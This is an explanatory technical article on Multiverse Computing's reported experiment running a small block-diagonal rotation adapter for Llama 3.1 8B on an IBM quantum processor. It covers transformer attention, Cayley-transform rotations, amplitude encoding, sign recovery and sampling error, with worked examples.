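# How Multiverse Computing's quantum adapters attach to a pretrained language model and run on IBM hardware

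## Language-model layers, adapters and qubits

In May 2026 Multiverse Computing, a Spanish quantum software and AI compression company, reported that it had run part of a language model on a quantum processor while the model generated text. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, which has about 8 billion downloadable weights, and the processor was IBM's 156-qubit ibm_basquecountry. The researchers inserted an adapter, a small trained module with 6,144 parameters, into one layer of the model. The first author, Borja Aizpurua, told Live Science that they trained the adapter on classical computers and used the quantum hardware only to run it. Multiverse Computing's *Talking to a Quantum Computer* (2026) reports as its main result a 1.4% improvement in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.877 to 8.752 on the WikiText benchmark. The company calls the work a hardware-feasibility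 milestone and claims no computational advantage over classical machines.

Understanding the experiment requires some knowledge of how a language model processes the numbers that represent a word and what a quantum circuit can do to four of those numbers at a time.

### From token to activation

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and in a sample of English text one token covers 3.94 characters on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the model family. For each token in the vocabulary, the 8B model stores a learned vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. When a token appears in a text, the model looks up its vector, which is the token's first activation. An activation here is the vector that represents a token at a given point in the model.

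The activation then passes through 32 layers, also known as transformer blocks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The model adds each part's output to that part's input, so a layer revises the vector rather than replacing it. The vector's length stays at 4,096 throughout.

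After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs through all 32 layers again to predict the next one.

Most of the arithmetic inside a layer consists of projections, which multiply a vector by a matrix of learned weights. A matrix with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns takes in 4,096 numbers and produces 1,024, each a weighted sum of all the inputs. A Llama-style layer has seven projections, which *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) lists as four in the attention part (query, key, value and output) and three in the feed-forward part (gate, up and down). The model rescales the activation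 vector to a roughly standard size just before it enters each part.

### Queries, keys and values

Attention starts with three projections of the same activation. For token $i$ with activation $x_i$, the layer computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and uses the results to weight their values. The textbook chapter *The Transformer* gives the calculation in two steps:

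$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing with $d$, which would make training harder.

In the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", the layer might compute weights at the token "it" of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "slept" and 0.1 for everything else. The output for "it" would then consist mostly of the value vector of "cat". The queries and keys determine these weights, which are then applied to the value vectors. Multiverse's adapter is attached only to the input of the value projection in a single layer, so it changes the content passed between tokens in that layer but not the layer's attention weights.

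A layer runs this calculation in parallel units called heads, which use shorter queries, keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads per layer, and each works with 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. In the original transformer, every query head has its own key head and value head, so a model of this size would need a value projection from 4,096 numbers to 4,096. Llama has only 8 value heads, so its value projection produces 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers.

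The smaller number is meant to reduce memory traffic. To generate a token, the model needs the keys and values of every earlier token. It keeps them in a cache and loads the whole cache at each step, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed that groups of query heads share one key head and one value head. Llama 3.1 8B has four query heads per group, which cuts the cache from 8,192 numbers per token and layer to 2,048.

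Ainslie and colleagues tested the idea on T5-XXL, a Google language model, by merging its key and value heads and training it a little further. With 8 groups, the time per sample fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.28, while the average score over seven datasets fell only from 47.2 to 47.1. Using a single key head and value head for the whole layer reduced the time to 0.24 seconds but lowered the score to 46.6. Llama 3 also uses 8 groups. The narrowing happens inside the value projection, so an adapter placed in front of it still acts on all 4,096 entries.

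The layer joins the results of the 32 heads into a vector of 4,096 numbers and multiplies it by the output projection. The feed-forward part follows:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\big[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big]$$

The gate and up projections each expand the 4,096 numbers to 14,336. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The down projection reduces the result back to 4,096 numbers.

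### Frozen weights and adapters

A model like Llama gets its weights from pretraining on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset, usually to improve the model at a particular task. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each new version takes as much storage as the original.

The alternative is to freeze the original weights, leaving them unchanged, and train a small number of new parameters. The computer still runs the whole model on each training example and traces the prediction error back through the frozen layers, but it updates only the new parameters, which saves memory. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) reduced the memory needed to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file holding what the model had learned for a task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

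An adapter is a small trainable module that engineers add to a frozen model in this way. Many adapters add a step between existing ones, which slows the model because the next frozen layer cannot start until the adapter finishes. Hu and colleagues measured the delay on GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model, with a single 128-token input on one graphics card. The unmodified model took 19.8 milliseconds, and two common adapter designs increased that to 23.9 and 25.8 milliseconds.

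Their own method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it, so that the output becomes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, with $r$ far smaller than the dimensions of $W_0$. Since $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$, engineers can add the two together after training, and the finished model runs as fast as the original.

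The Multiverse adapter applies many small rotation matrices to the activation before it enters the frozen value projection, whereas LoRA adds a term to a projection's output.

### Perplexity

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, ask which word is likely to come next after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". "Blue", "green" or "clear" would do; "refrigerator" would not. A good language model gives high probability to the words that actually come next, and perplexity turns this into a single number for a whole text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

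$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

Perplexity is calculated by taking the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token, averaging the logarithms, changing the sign and exponentiating the result.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text. The natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079, which average −1.386, so the perplexity is $e^{1.386} = 4$. A model that narrowed each token down to four equally likely candidates would get the same score. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that spread its probability evenly over Llama's vocabulary would score about 128,000.

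If perplexity falls by 1%, the model gives the actual tokens about 1% more probability on average (a geometric average), for instance 0.101 instead of 0.100. Some benchmarks divide the sum of the log probabilities by the number of words instead of tokens, which gives a higher perplexity for the same model. The WikiText figures for the Multiverse adapter are per word, so they can be compared with one another but not with per-token perplexities.

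Perplexity is an imperfect measure of quality. *HPC-Coder* (2023), a paper on language models for parallel programs, points out that perplexity measures a model's confidence, not its accuracy, though models with lower perplexity generally do better at practical tasks too. Vaswani and colleagues found that training their translation models with a technique that discourages very confident predictions made perplexity worse but improved accuracy and translation scores.

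### Qubits, gates and shots

A bit is either 0 or 1. Measuring a qubit also gives 0 or 1, but before the measurement, its state is a vector of two numbers called amplitudes, one for each outcome. The amplitudes can be complex, and the squares of their absolute values must add up to 1. For example, $(0.6, -0.8)$ is a valid state because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$.

Measuring a qubit returns a single reading, 0 or 1, not the amplitudes themselves. The probability of each reading is the squared absolute value of the corresponding amplitude. For the state $(0.6, -0.8)$, the probability is 36% for 0 and 64% for 1. The state $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives the same probabilities, so the minus sign does not affect the readings.

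The sign still matters before the measurement. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, a course text written for IBM (Watrous, 2025), illustrates this with the states $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1)$ and $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1)$. Measured directly, each state gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a standard operation called the Hadamard gate is applied before the measurement, the first state always gives 0 and the second always gives 1.

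A gate multiplies the vector of amplitudes by a unitary matrix. A matrix $U$ is unitary if $U^\dagger U = I$, where $U^\dagger$ is $U$ flipped across its diagonal with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate, and $I$ is the identity matrix. As Watrous explains, this is the same as requiring that the matrix never change the length of a vector. Gates must preserve length because the squared magnitudes of the amplitudes are probabilities, which have to add up to 1. A unitary matrix whose entries are all real numbers, such as a rotation matrix, is called orthogonal. The matrices in the Multiverse adapter are all real.

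Measurement destroys the original amplitudes and leaves the qubit in the state that matches the reading. Each further reading requires preparing the state and applying the gates again. One such run, including its measurement, is called a shot. The share of $N$ shots that give a particular reading is an estimate of its probability $p$, with a typical error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For a probability of 0.25 and 1,000 shots, the error is about 0.014, and halving it takes four times as many shots.

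Two qubits together have four possible readings, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and so four amplitudes. This is enough to hold a vector of four numbers, once the vector has length 1. Take the numbers $(2, 4, -1, 2)$. Their squares add up to 25, so the length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives a valid state:

$$0.4\,|00\rangle + 0.8\,|01\rangle - 0.2\,|10\rangle + 0.4\,|11\rangle$$

The symbol $|00\rangle$ stands for the state in which both qubits are certain to read 0, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. Measuring the pair would give 00 in 16% of shots, 01 in 64%, 10 in 4% and 11 in 16%. The state no longer contains the length of 5, so a classical computer has to store it if it is needed later.

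This state is entangled, which means that it cannot be reproduced by describing each qubit separately. Two separate qubits can only produce states in which the first amplitude times the fourth equals the second times the third, and here the products are 0.16 and −0.16. A circuit that loads arbitrary groups of four numbers therefore needs gates that act on both qubits together. A two-qubit gate is a 4 × 4 unitary matrix that multiplies the vector of four amplitudes.

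Each additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so twelve qubits have 4,096, the same as the number of entries in a Llama activation. However, the circuits that Multiverse ran use only two qubits each and hold four entries at a time.

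## The adapter as 1,024 small rotations

Multiverse's researchers placed the adapter on the input side of the value projection in the 7th attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a site they chose after profiling several other layers. With the adapter in place, the value vector of a token with activation $x$ changes from $W_V x$ to

$$v = W_V\,(U x),$$

where $U$ is an orthogonal matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The equation leaves out the input-sign rule, which gives each entry of the rotated vector the sign of the corresponding entry of $x$, because measuring qubits does not reveal signs.

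### Where the adapter attaches

The Llama code in MindNLP, an open-source library, defines the query, key and value projections as three separate linear maps, so engineers can change the input of one without affecting the other two. Here, the query and key projections still receive the original activation.

The layers before the adapter also run unchanged, so for a given text the attention weights in the 7th layer are the same as in the unmodified model. The changed values alter that layer's output, which becomes part of the activation that all later layers work on. From the 8th layer onwards, the queries and keys therefore change as well, even though the weights used to compute them do not.

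The adapter is an extra step in front of the value projection, which keeps all 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 of its frozen weights. Multiverse Computing says a quantum-circuit component "replaced" part of the model, but the researchers did not remove anything from the original model.

Multiverse's researchers call this layer both "7th attention layer" and "v_proj-7", which may not be the same layer. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) reproduces Hugging Face's list of the components of Llama 3 8B, where the layers are numbered from 0 to 31, so number 7 is the eighth layer. The mathematics is the same either way, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which layer was used.

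### Groups of four

The adapter splits the 4,096 entries of the activation into 1,024 groups of four consecutive entries. Each group is multiplied by its own 4 × 4 orthogonal matrix, or block, which corresponds to one two-qubit gate. After training, the blocks are fixed, and the adapter applies all of them to every token.

Written as a single matrix, the adapter has the blocks along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

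$$U = \begin{pmatrix} Q_1 & & & \\ & Q_2 & & \\ & & \ddots & \\ & & & Q_{1024} \end{pmatrix}$$

A full matrix of this size has about 16.8 million entries. Here, at most 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 of them are nonzero, or about one in a thousand.

Entries in different groups do not mix inside the adapter. The first entry of the output depends on entries 1 to 4 of the input, and a change to entry 5 has no effect on it. The groups come together only in the frozen value projection. To see how, cut $W_V$ into 1,024 vertical strips $W_1, \dots, W_{1024}$, each four columns wide, and write $x_g$ for the four entries in group $g$. Then

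$$v = \sum_{g=1}^{1024} W_g\, Q_g\, x_g.$$

Every entry of the value vector is a sum of contributions from all 1,024 groups, and the adapter changes each contribution before the projection adds them up.

Multiplying $W_g$ by $Q_g$ first gives the same result by rotating the frozen weights instead of the activation. If the adapter were only a rotation, engineers could therefore multiply it into the value projection once after training and run the model at its original speed, as they can with LoRA. The input-sign rule prevents this because the signs differ from token to token.

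This structure limits what the adapter can learn. A block preserves the length of its group, so it cannot make a group of entries stronger or weaker; it can only redistribute the same total among the four. (The input-sign rule does not change this, since the length of a vector does not depend on the signs of its entries.)

The grouping is arbitrary because it depends only on the order in which the model stores the entries. Entry 4 shares a block with entry 3 but not with entry 5, regardless of whether the three are related. *Group and Shuffle* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning with orthogonal matrices, argues that block-diagonal matrices can be too restrictive for this reason. It proposes combining them with permutations, which reorder the entries so that different ones share a block. Multiverse's adapter has a single set of blocks and no reordering.

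### The Cayley transform

If training changed the 16 entries of a block directly, the matrix would almost certainly stop being orthogonal after the first training step, and a quantum processor could no longer apply it as a gate. The researchers therefore train a different set of numbers, which can take any values, and use a formula called the Cayley transform to turn them into an orthogonal matrix.

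The trained numbers fill a skew-symmetric matrix, which is one that changes sign when flipped across its diagonal, so that $K^\top = -K$. For a 4 × 4 block it looks like this:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & K_{12} & K_{13} & K_{14} \\ -K_{12} & 0 & K_{23} & K_{24} \\ -K_{13} & -K_{23} & 0 & K_{34} \\ -K_{14} & -K_{24} & -K_{34} & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries have to be zero, because each must equal its own negative. The entries below the diagonal repeat those above it with the opposite sign. That leaves six free numbers. The block is then

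$$Q = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{2}K\right)\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}K\right)^{-1}.$$

The proof that $Q$ is orthogonal takes a few lines. *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation* (2025) gives it for the same formula without the factor of one half. Write $A = K/2$, which is also skew-symmetric. Transposing a product reverses the order of its factors, and transposing $A$ changes its sign, so

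$$Q^\top = (I - A)^{-1}(I + A).$$

Multiplying by $Q$ gives

$$Q^\top Q = (I - A)^{-1}(I + A)(I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

The two factors in the middle can change places, because both $(I+A)(I-A)$ and $(I-A)(I+A)$ equal $I - A^2$. After the swap, each factor stands next to its own inverse:

$$Q^\top Q = (I - A)^{-1}(I - A)\,(I + A)(I + A)^{-1} = I.$$

The proof requires $I + A$ to have an inverse, which it always does when $A$ is real and skew-symmetric. For any real vector $z$, the number $z^\top A z$ is zero, because transposing it leaves it unchanged but also reverses its sign. So $z^\top (I + A) z$ is the squared length of $z$, and $I + A$ cannot turn a non-zero vector into zero. The same argument applies to $I - A$. The result is therefore an orthogonal matrix whatever values the six numbers take during training.

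If all six are zero, then $K = 0$ and $Q = I \cdot I^{-1} = I$, the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. A model whose adapter starts there behaves like the original at first and moves away from it gradually. *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (2025) uses this starting point in a method that trains language models by rotating their weight matrices. The trained Llama adapter is still fairly close to the identity. When Multiverse's researchers decomposed it into simpler components, the identity component had a strength of about 0.95, compared with 1 for the identity matrix itself.

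The Cayley transform produces only orthogonal matrices with determinant 1, which are rotations. This excludes those with determinant −1, which include a reflection. According to *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation*, earlier experiments indicate that this restriction does not hurt performance. The transform also cannot produce rotations that turn some direction by exactly 180 degrees, but it can get arbitrarily close to them.

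Orthogonal finetuning, a method for ordinary computers, used the Cayley transform to make block-diagonal rotations before the quantum experiment did. The transform requires a matrix inverse, which is slow to compute for large matrices and can be numerically unstable, so *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (2025) replaces it with an approximation. With 4 × 4 blocks, the inverse takes very little computation.

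### A worked example

Take a block with $K_{12} = 2/3$ and the other five numbers equal to zero. Only the first two coordinates are involved, so it is enough to follow the upper left corner of each matrix:

$$I - \tfrac{1}{2}K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac13 \\ \tfrac13 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}K\right)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac13 \\ -\tfrac13 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = 0.9 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac13 \\ \tfrac13 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

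The factor 0.9 is one divided by the determinant, $1 + 1/9$. Multiplying the two matrices and putting the other two coordinates back gives

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a rotation of the first two coordinates by about 36.9 degrees, the angle whose cosine is 0.8 and whose sine is 0.6. Applied to the four numbers $(2, 4, -1, 2)$, it gives

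$$(0.8 \cdot 2 - 0.6 \cdot 4,\;\; 0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 4,\;\; -1,\;\; 2) = (-0.8,\; 4.4,\; -1,\; 2).$$

The squares of the new entries add up to 25 (0.64 + 19.36 + 1 + 4), the same as before, so the length is still 5. The first entry has gone from positive to negative, and the input-sign rule would make it +0.8.

When $K_{12}$ is the only non-zero number, the angle $\theta$ is given by $\tan(\theta/2) = K_{12}/2$. For small values, $\theta$ in radians is nearly equal to $K_{12}$. A value of 2 gives a quarter turn, and a half turn would need an infinite value.

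Each of the six free numbers belongs to one pair of coordinates, such as $K_{12}$ to the first and second or $K_{34}$ to the third and fourth. When several are non-zero, they combine into one four-dimensional rotation, which generally turns two perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. Two of the six degrees of freedom set the angles, and the other four set the direction of the planes.

### Counting the parameters

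A skew-symmetric matrix with $b$ rows and $b$ columns has $b(b-1)/2$ entries above its diagonal. A 4 × 4 block therefore has 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 parameters, and the adapter has

$$1{,}024 \times 6 = 6{,}144.$$

Multiverse's researchers write the formula for the number of parameters per block as $n(n-1)/2$, where $n$ is the size of the matrix, which is 4 for two qubits. Elsewhere they use $n$ for the number of qubits. Substituting 2 into the formula would wrongly give one parameter per block and a total of 1,024.

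Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion parameters, so the adapter adds about 0.77 parameters per million. Its parameter count is about 0.15% of the 4.2 million weights in the value projection alone. The smallest LoRA adapter for the same projection, with $r = 1$, would have 4,096 + 1,024 = 5,120 parameters, so the two methods can be about equally compact.

The number of parameters depends on the block size. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (2023) gives the count for $d$ entries cut into $r$ equal blocks as $d(d/r - 1)/2$. With $d$ = 4,096 and $r$ = 1,024, this is again 6,144. Blocks of eight entries would need 14,336 parameters, and a single block that rotates all 4,096 entries together would need almost 8.4 million.

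The researchers also tested that single large rotation and an unconstrained matrix of the same size, in which training can set every entry freely. Another version they tested had 192 adapters made of 4 × 4 blocks, spread over the whole model. They report its perplexity but not the number of added parameters.

The missing number can be worked out from the shape of the model. Dividing 192 adapters among 32 layers gives six per layer, although each layer has seven projections. The component list in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* suggests which one the researchers left out. The query, key, value, output, gate and up projections all take 4,096 numbers as input, so each needs an adapter of 6,144 parameters. The down projection takes 14,336. If it is the one without an adapter, the total is

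$$32 \times 6 \times 6{,}144 = 1{,}179{,}648,$$

or about 1.18 million. An adapter for the down projection would need 3,584 blocks and 21,504 parameters. If the researchers included it and omitted one of the others, the total would be about 1.67 million instead.

| Adapter for Llama 3.1 8B | Calculation | Added parameters | Share of 8.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 rotations, one projection | 1,024 × 6 | 6,144 | 0.00008% |
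| 4 × 4 rotations, 192 projections | 32 × 6 × 6,144 | 1,179,648 (derived) | 0.015% |
| One 4,096 × 4,096 rotation, one projection | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 | 8,386,560 | 0.10% |
| Unconstrained 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, one projection | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 0.21% |

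## Encoding, measurement and the lost signs

To run the adapter on a quantum processor, a classical computer has to load each group of four entries into two qubits and turn the measurements back into four numbers. Because of the input-sign rule, the adapter's computation is not quite a rotation.

### One group of four, step by step

Take the group $x = (1, 2, 2, 4)$ and the block from the worked example above, which rotates the first two entries and leaves the others alone. The correct result is

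$$Qx = (0.8 \cdot 1 - 0.6 \cdot 2,\;\; 0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot 2,\;\; 2,\;\; 4) = (-0.4,\; 2.2,\; 2,\; 4).$$

The classical computer calculates the length of the group, $\sqrt{1 + 4 + 4 + 16} = 5$, and stores it together with the four signs, which are all positive here. It then divides the group by 5 to get a valid quantum state.

Amplitude encoding then loads the normalised vector into two qubits, so that its entries become the state's amplitudes. The researchers use `initialize`, a function in IBM's Qiskit software that builds the loading circuit from a list of amplitudes. According to IBM's quantum computing lesson *Data encoding*, this takes a great many gates for long vectors. Negative entries become negative amplitudes, so the gate works with the correct signs. If the second entry were −2 instead of 2, the first result would be 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.

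The gate then multiplies the four amplitudes by the block. The researchers give Qiskit the transpose of $Q$, a choice they attribute to the software's conventions. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to get this right, because the transpose of a rotation is the rotation in the opposite direction. Rotating the example in the wrong direction would give $(2, 1, 2, 4)$.

Finally, the processor measures both qubits. It repeats the whole circuit 8,192 times, and the classical computer counts how often each of the four readings occurs. If reading $k$ occurs $c_k$ times in $N$ shots, the output is

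$$\hat{y}_k = \sqrt{\frac{c_k}{N}} \cdot \operatorname{sgn}(x_k) \cdot \lVert x \rVert,$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}(x_k)$ is the stored sign, +1 or −1, and $\lVert x \rVert$ is the stored length. The square root turns a frequency, which estimates a squared amplitude, into an estimate of the amplitude's size. For the example, the expected counts lead to these outputs:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
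|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Amplitude before the gate | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Amplitude after the gate | −0.08 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Probability | 0.0064 | 0.1936 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Expected count in 8,192 shots | 52 | 1,586 | 1,311 | 5,243 |
| Output | +0.4 | 2.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Correct result | −0.4 | 2.2 | 2 | 4 |

Three entries are right. The first has the right size and the wrong sign.

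### Recovering a sign by interference

Amplitudes of −0.08 and 0.08 both give a probability of 0.0064, so taking more shots cannot distinguish them. Recovering the signs requires interference, in which extra gates combine amplitudes before the measurement so that the signs affect the probabilities. The Hadamard gate does this for a single qubit. *Accelerated search for global extrema in structured quantum signals* (Bharadwaj and Sreenivasan, 2026) also uses interference to find the signs of the extreme values that its algorithm selects.

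Kerenidis, Landman and Mathur (2021), in *Classical and Quantum Algorithms for Orthogonal Neural Networks*, had to solve this problem for a neural network layer much like Multiverse's adapter. They trained small orthogonal matrices on a classical computer and ran them on IBM processors with 5 and 16 qubits. One of their methods compares neighbouring entries by rotating each pair by 45 degrees just before the measurement. The two probabilities then depend on the sum and the difference of the amplitudes. For the first two entries of the example, they are

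$$\frac{(-0.08 + 0.44)^2}{2} = 0.0648, \qquad \frac{(-0.08 - 0.44)^2}{2} = 0.1352.$$

The difference gives the larger probability, so the two signs must be opposite. The method needs three times as many runs because it also measures the original circuit and a version with the pairs shifted by one position. It shows only which signs agree, so Kerenidis and colleagues assume the first entry is positive. In Llama, a wrong assumption would reverse every sign in a group, and the value projection would subtract a contribution it should add.

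The method used on the hardware preserves the signs by comparing every entry with a known positive number. It adds one qubit and a reference vector whose entries are all equal (0.5 each for four entries). For an output entry with amplitude $y$, the probability of measuring that entry together with a 0 on the extra qubit is $(y + 0.5)^2/4$, and the probability of measuring it with a 1 is $(y - 0.5)^2/4$. For the first entry, $y = -0.08$, so these probabilities are 0.0441 and 0.0841. In 8,192 shots, it would come up about 361 times with a 0 and 689 times with a 1. The higher count for 1 shows that the entry is negative.

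*A Quantum Interior Point Method for LPs and SDPs* (2018) describes a more sensitive version that measures the sizes first and then uses them as the reference. With a reference of 0.08, the probabilities for the first entry become 0 and 0.0064. The entry would come up only about 52 times, but the extra qubit would read 1 each time. However, each input needs a second circuit, which can't be prepared until the first circuit's results are in.

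Kerenidis and colleagues tested their layers on 500 images of handwritten sixes and nines. A layer with four inputs classified 98.0% correctly on the quantum processor and 98.4% in simulation. With eight inputs, the figures were 95.0% and 97.4%. A network with two layers, which required reading out and reloading the data between them, classified 82.8% correctly on the processor and 98.2% in simulation. Both hardware errors and the limited number of shots contributed to these losses. Recovering the signs in Multiverse's adapter would require either more runs or a third qubit for every group. The third qubit would add gates and reduce the number of groups that fit on the processor at once.

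### The input-sign rule

Multiverse's researchers do without the extra measurements. With the input-sign rule, the adapter as a whole computes

$$f(x) = |Qx| \odot \operatorname{sgn}(x),$$

where $|Qx|$ is the rotated vector with all its minus signs removed.

Like a rotation, this map preserves the length of the group if no input entry is zero. It also leaves the activation unchanged when $Q$ is the identity, because $|x| \odot \operatorname{sgn}(x) = x$.

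This map is not linear, unlike a rotation. A linear map gives the same result whether two vectors are added before or after it is applied. The example block maps first two entries of $(1, 2)$ to $(0.4, 2.2)$, and $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$. These results sum to $(1.4, 4.2)$, but applying the map to the sum $(3, 3)$ gives $(0.6, 4.2)$.

The map cannot flip a sign either. When the rotation would push an entry past zero, the output moves back away from zero instead of crossing it. If the first entry of the example falls gradually from 3 while the others stay the same, the first output falls from 1.2 to 0 at an input of 1.5, then rises again. When the input crosses zero, the output jumps. An input of 0.1 gives +1.12 and an input of −0.1 gives −1.28, whereas the true rotation would give −1.12 and −1.28. Two tokens with almost identical activations can therefore receive very different outputs. The trained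 Llama adapter is on average closer to the identity than this block, so its jumps should usually be smaller.

The input-sign rule also makes some different blocks equivalent. Multiplying a row of $Q$ by −1 changes only the sign of one result, and the rule discards that sign. This removes one limitation of the Cayley transform, which cannot produce matrices that include a reflection. Negating one row of such a matrix turns it into a rotation that gives exactly the same output under the rule.

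One control experiment illustrates this equivalence. The researchers took a single adapter in SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, and replaced its trained blocks with diagonal matrices whose entries were randomly +1 or −1. The perplexity was 35.27 for all three random choices, the same as with identity blocks.

### Testing the rule on SmolLM2

The researchers justify the rule by experiment rather than theory. They first compressed SmolLM2 to 94.8 million parameters, which raised its WikiText perplexity from 24.10 to 35.31, and then added adapters in 9 layers. They simulated all the measurements in this experiment on classical computers.

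Making every output of the adapters non-negative raised the perplexity to 42.47, about 20% worse than the compressed model without adapters. The signs carry much of the information in an activation, so even an adapter that rotated nothing would do damage if it replaced $x$ with $|x|$. In a second version without signs, the researchers estimated the magnitudes of the outputs from simulated shots and got a perplexity of 41.49. This was better than the exact calculation, which is odd because sampling should only add errors, and the researchers do not explain it.

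Restoring the input signs lowered the perplexity to 35.05, slightly better than the compressed model. The full trained adapter reached 34.86, a 1.3% improvement over the compressed model. The researchers' description suggests that the further drop came from training the blocks with the sign rule in place. Training can then avoid rotations that only work with the correct signs.

The comparison with non-negative outputs shows that the adapter needs signs, but not whether the input's signs are as good as the true ones. Another experiment bears on that question. With 4 × 4 blocks in front of 210 projections of the compressed model, true rotations gave a perplexity of 34.73 and the input-sign rule gave 34.68. For blocks of this size, measuring the true signs would apparently have brought no benefit, so the researchers had little reason to pay for the extra circuits. (With the largest blocks they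 tested, the true signs did clearly better.)

### Sampling error

Even with perfect hardware, the outputs would vary from one run to the next, because the counts are random. The frequency $c_k/N$ estimates the probability $p$ with a typical error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The amplitude's size is $a = \sqrt{p}$, and a small change in $p$ changes $a$ by that amount times the derivative, $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. The typical error of the amplitude is therefore

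$$\sigma_a \approx \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}} \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{2\sqrt{N}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 8,192 shots, the upper limit is about 0.0055.

The $\sqrt{p}$ has cancelled out, so small amplitudes have nearly the same absolute error as medium-sized ones, and a much larger error relative to their size. In the example, multiplying by the length of 5 gives the errors in the outputs:

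| Size of the output | Typical error at 8,192 shots | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.028 | 6.9% |
| 2.2 | 0.025 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.025 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.4% |

The formula assumes that each reading occurs many times, so it is unreliable for very small entries. An amplitude of 0.01 has a probability of 0.0001, so its reading should occur 0.8 times on average in 8,192 shots. In about 44% of runs it would not occur at all, and the output would be practically zero (the researchers replace a frequency of zero with $10^{-12}$ before taking the square root). A single occurrence would give an amplitude of $1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.011$, and two would give 0.016, so the output cannot take a value between practically zero and 0.011. Kerenidis and colleagues note that their procedure will most probably set entries below its error threshold to zero.

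These entries contribute little to the group, however. Adding up the squared errors of all four amplitudes gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{1 - p_k}{4N} = \frac{4 - 1}{4N} = \frac{3}{4N},$$

whatever the four numbers are. The square root of this is 0.0096 for 8,192 shots, so the typical error is about 1% of the group's length. The same percentage applies to the whole activation of 4,096 entries, because the processor measures every group with the same number of shots. *Fully Quantum Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Malware Records* (2026), which uses the same square-root method to read out a quantum state, proves a limit that does not depend on the approximation. For $D$ amplitudes and $S$ shots, the expected total squared error is at most $(D-1)/S$. With four amplitudes and 8,192 shots, that guarantees a typical error of no more than 1.9%.

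Because of the factor $D - 1$, small groups need fewer shots in total. A single 12-qubit circuit holding all 4,096 entries would need 4,095 / 3 = 1,365 times as many shots as one two-qubit circuit to reach the same total error. But it would replace 1,024 two-qubit circuits, so the total number of shots would rise by only a third.

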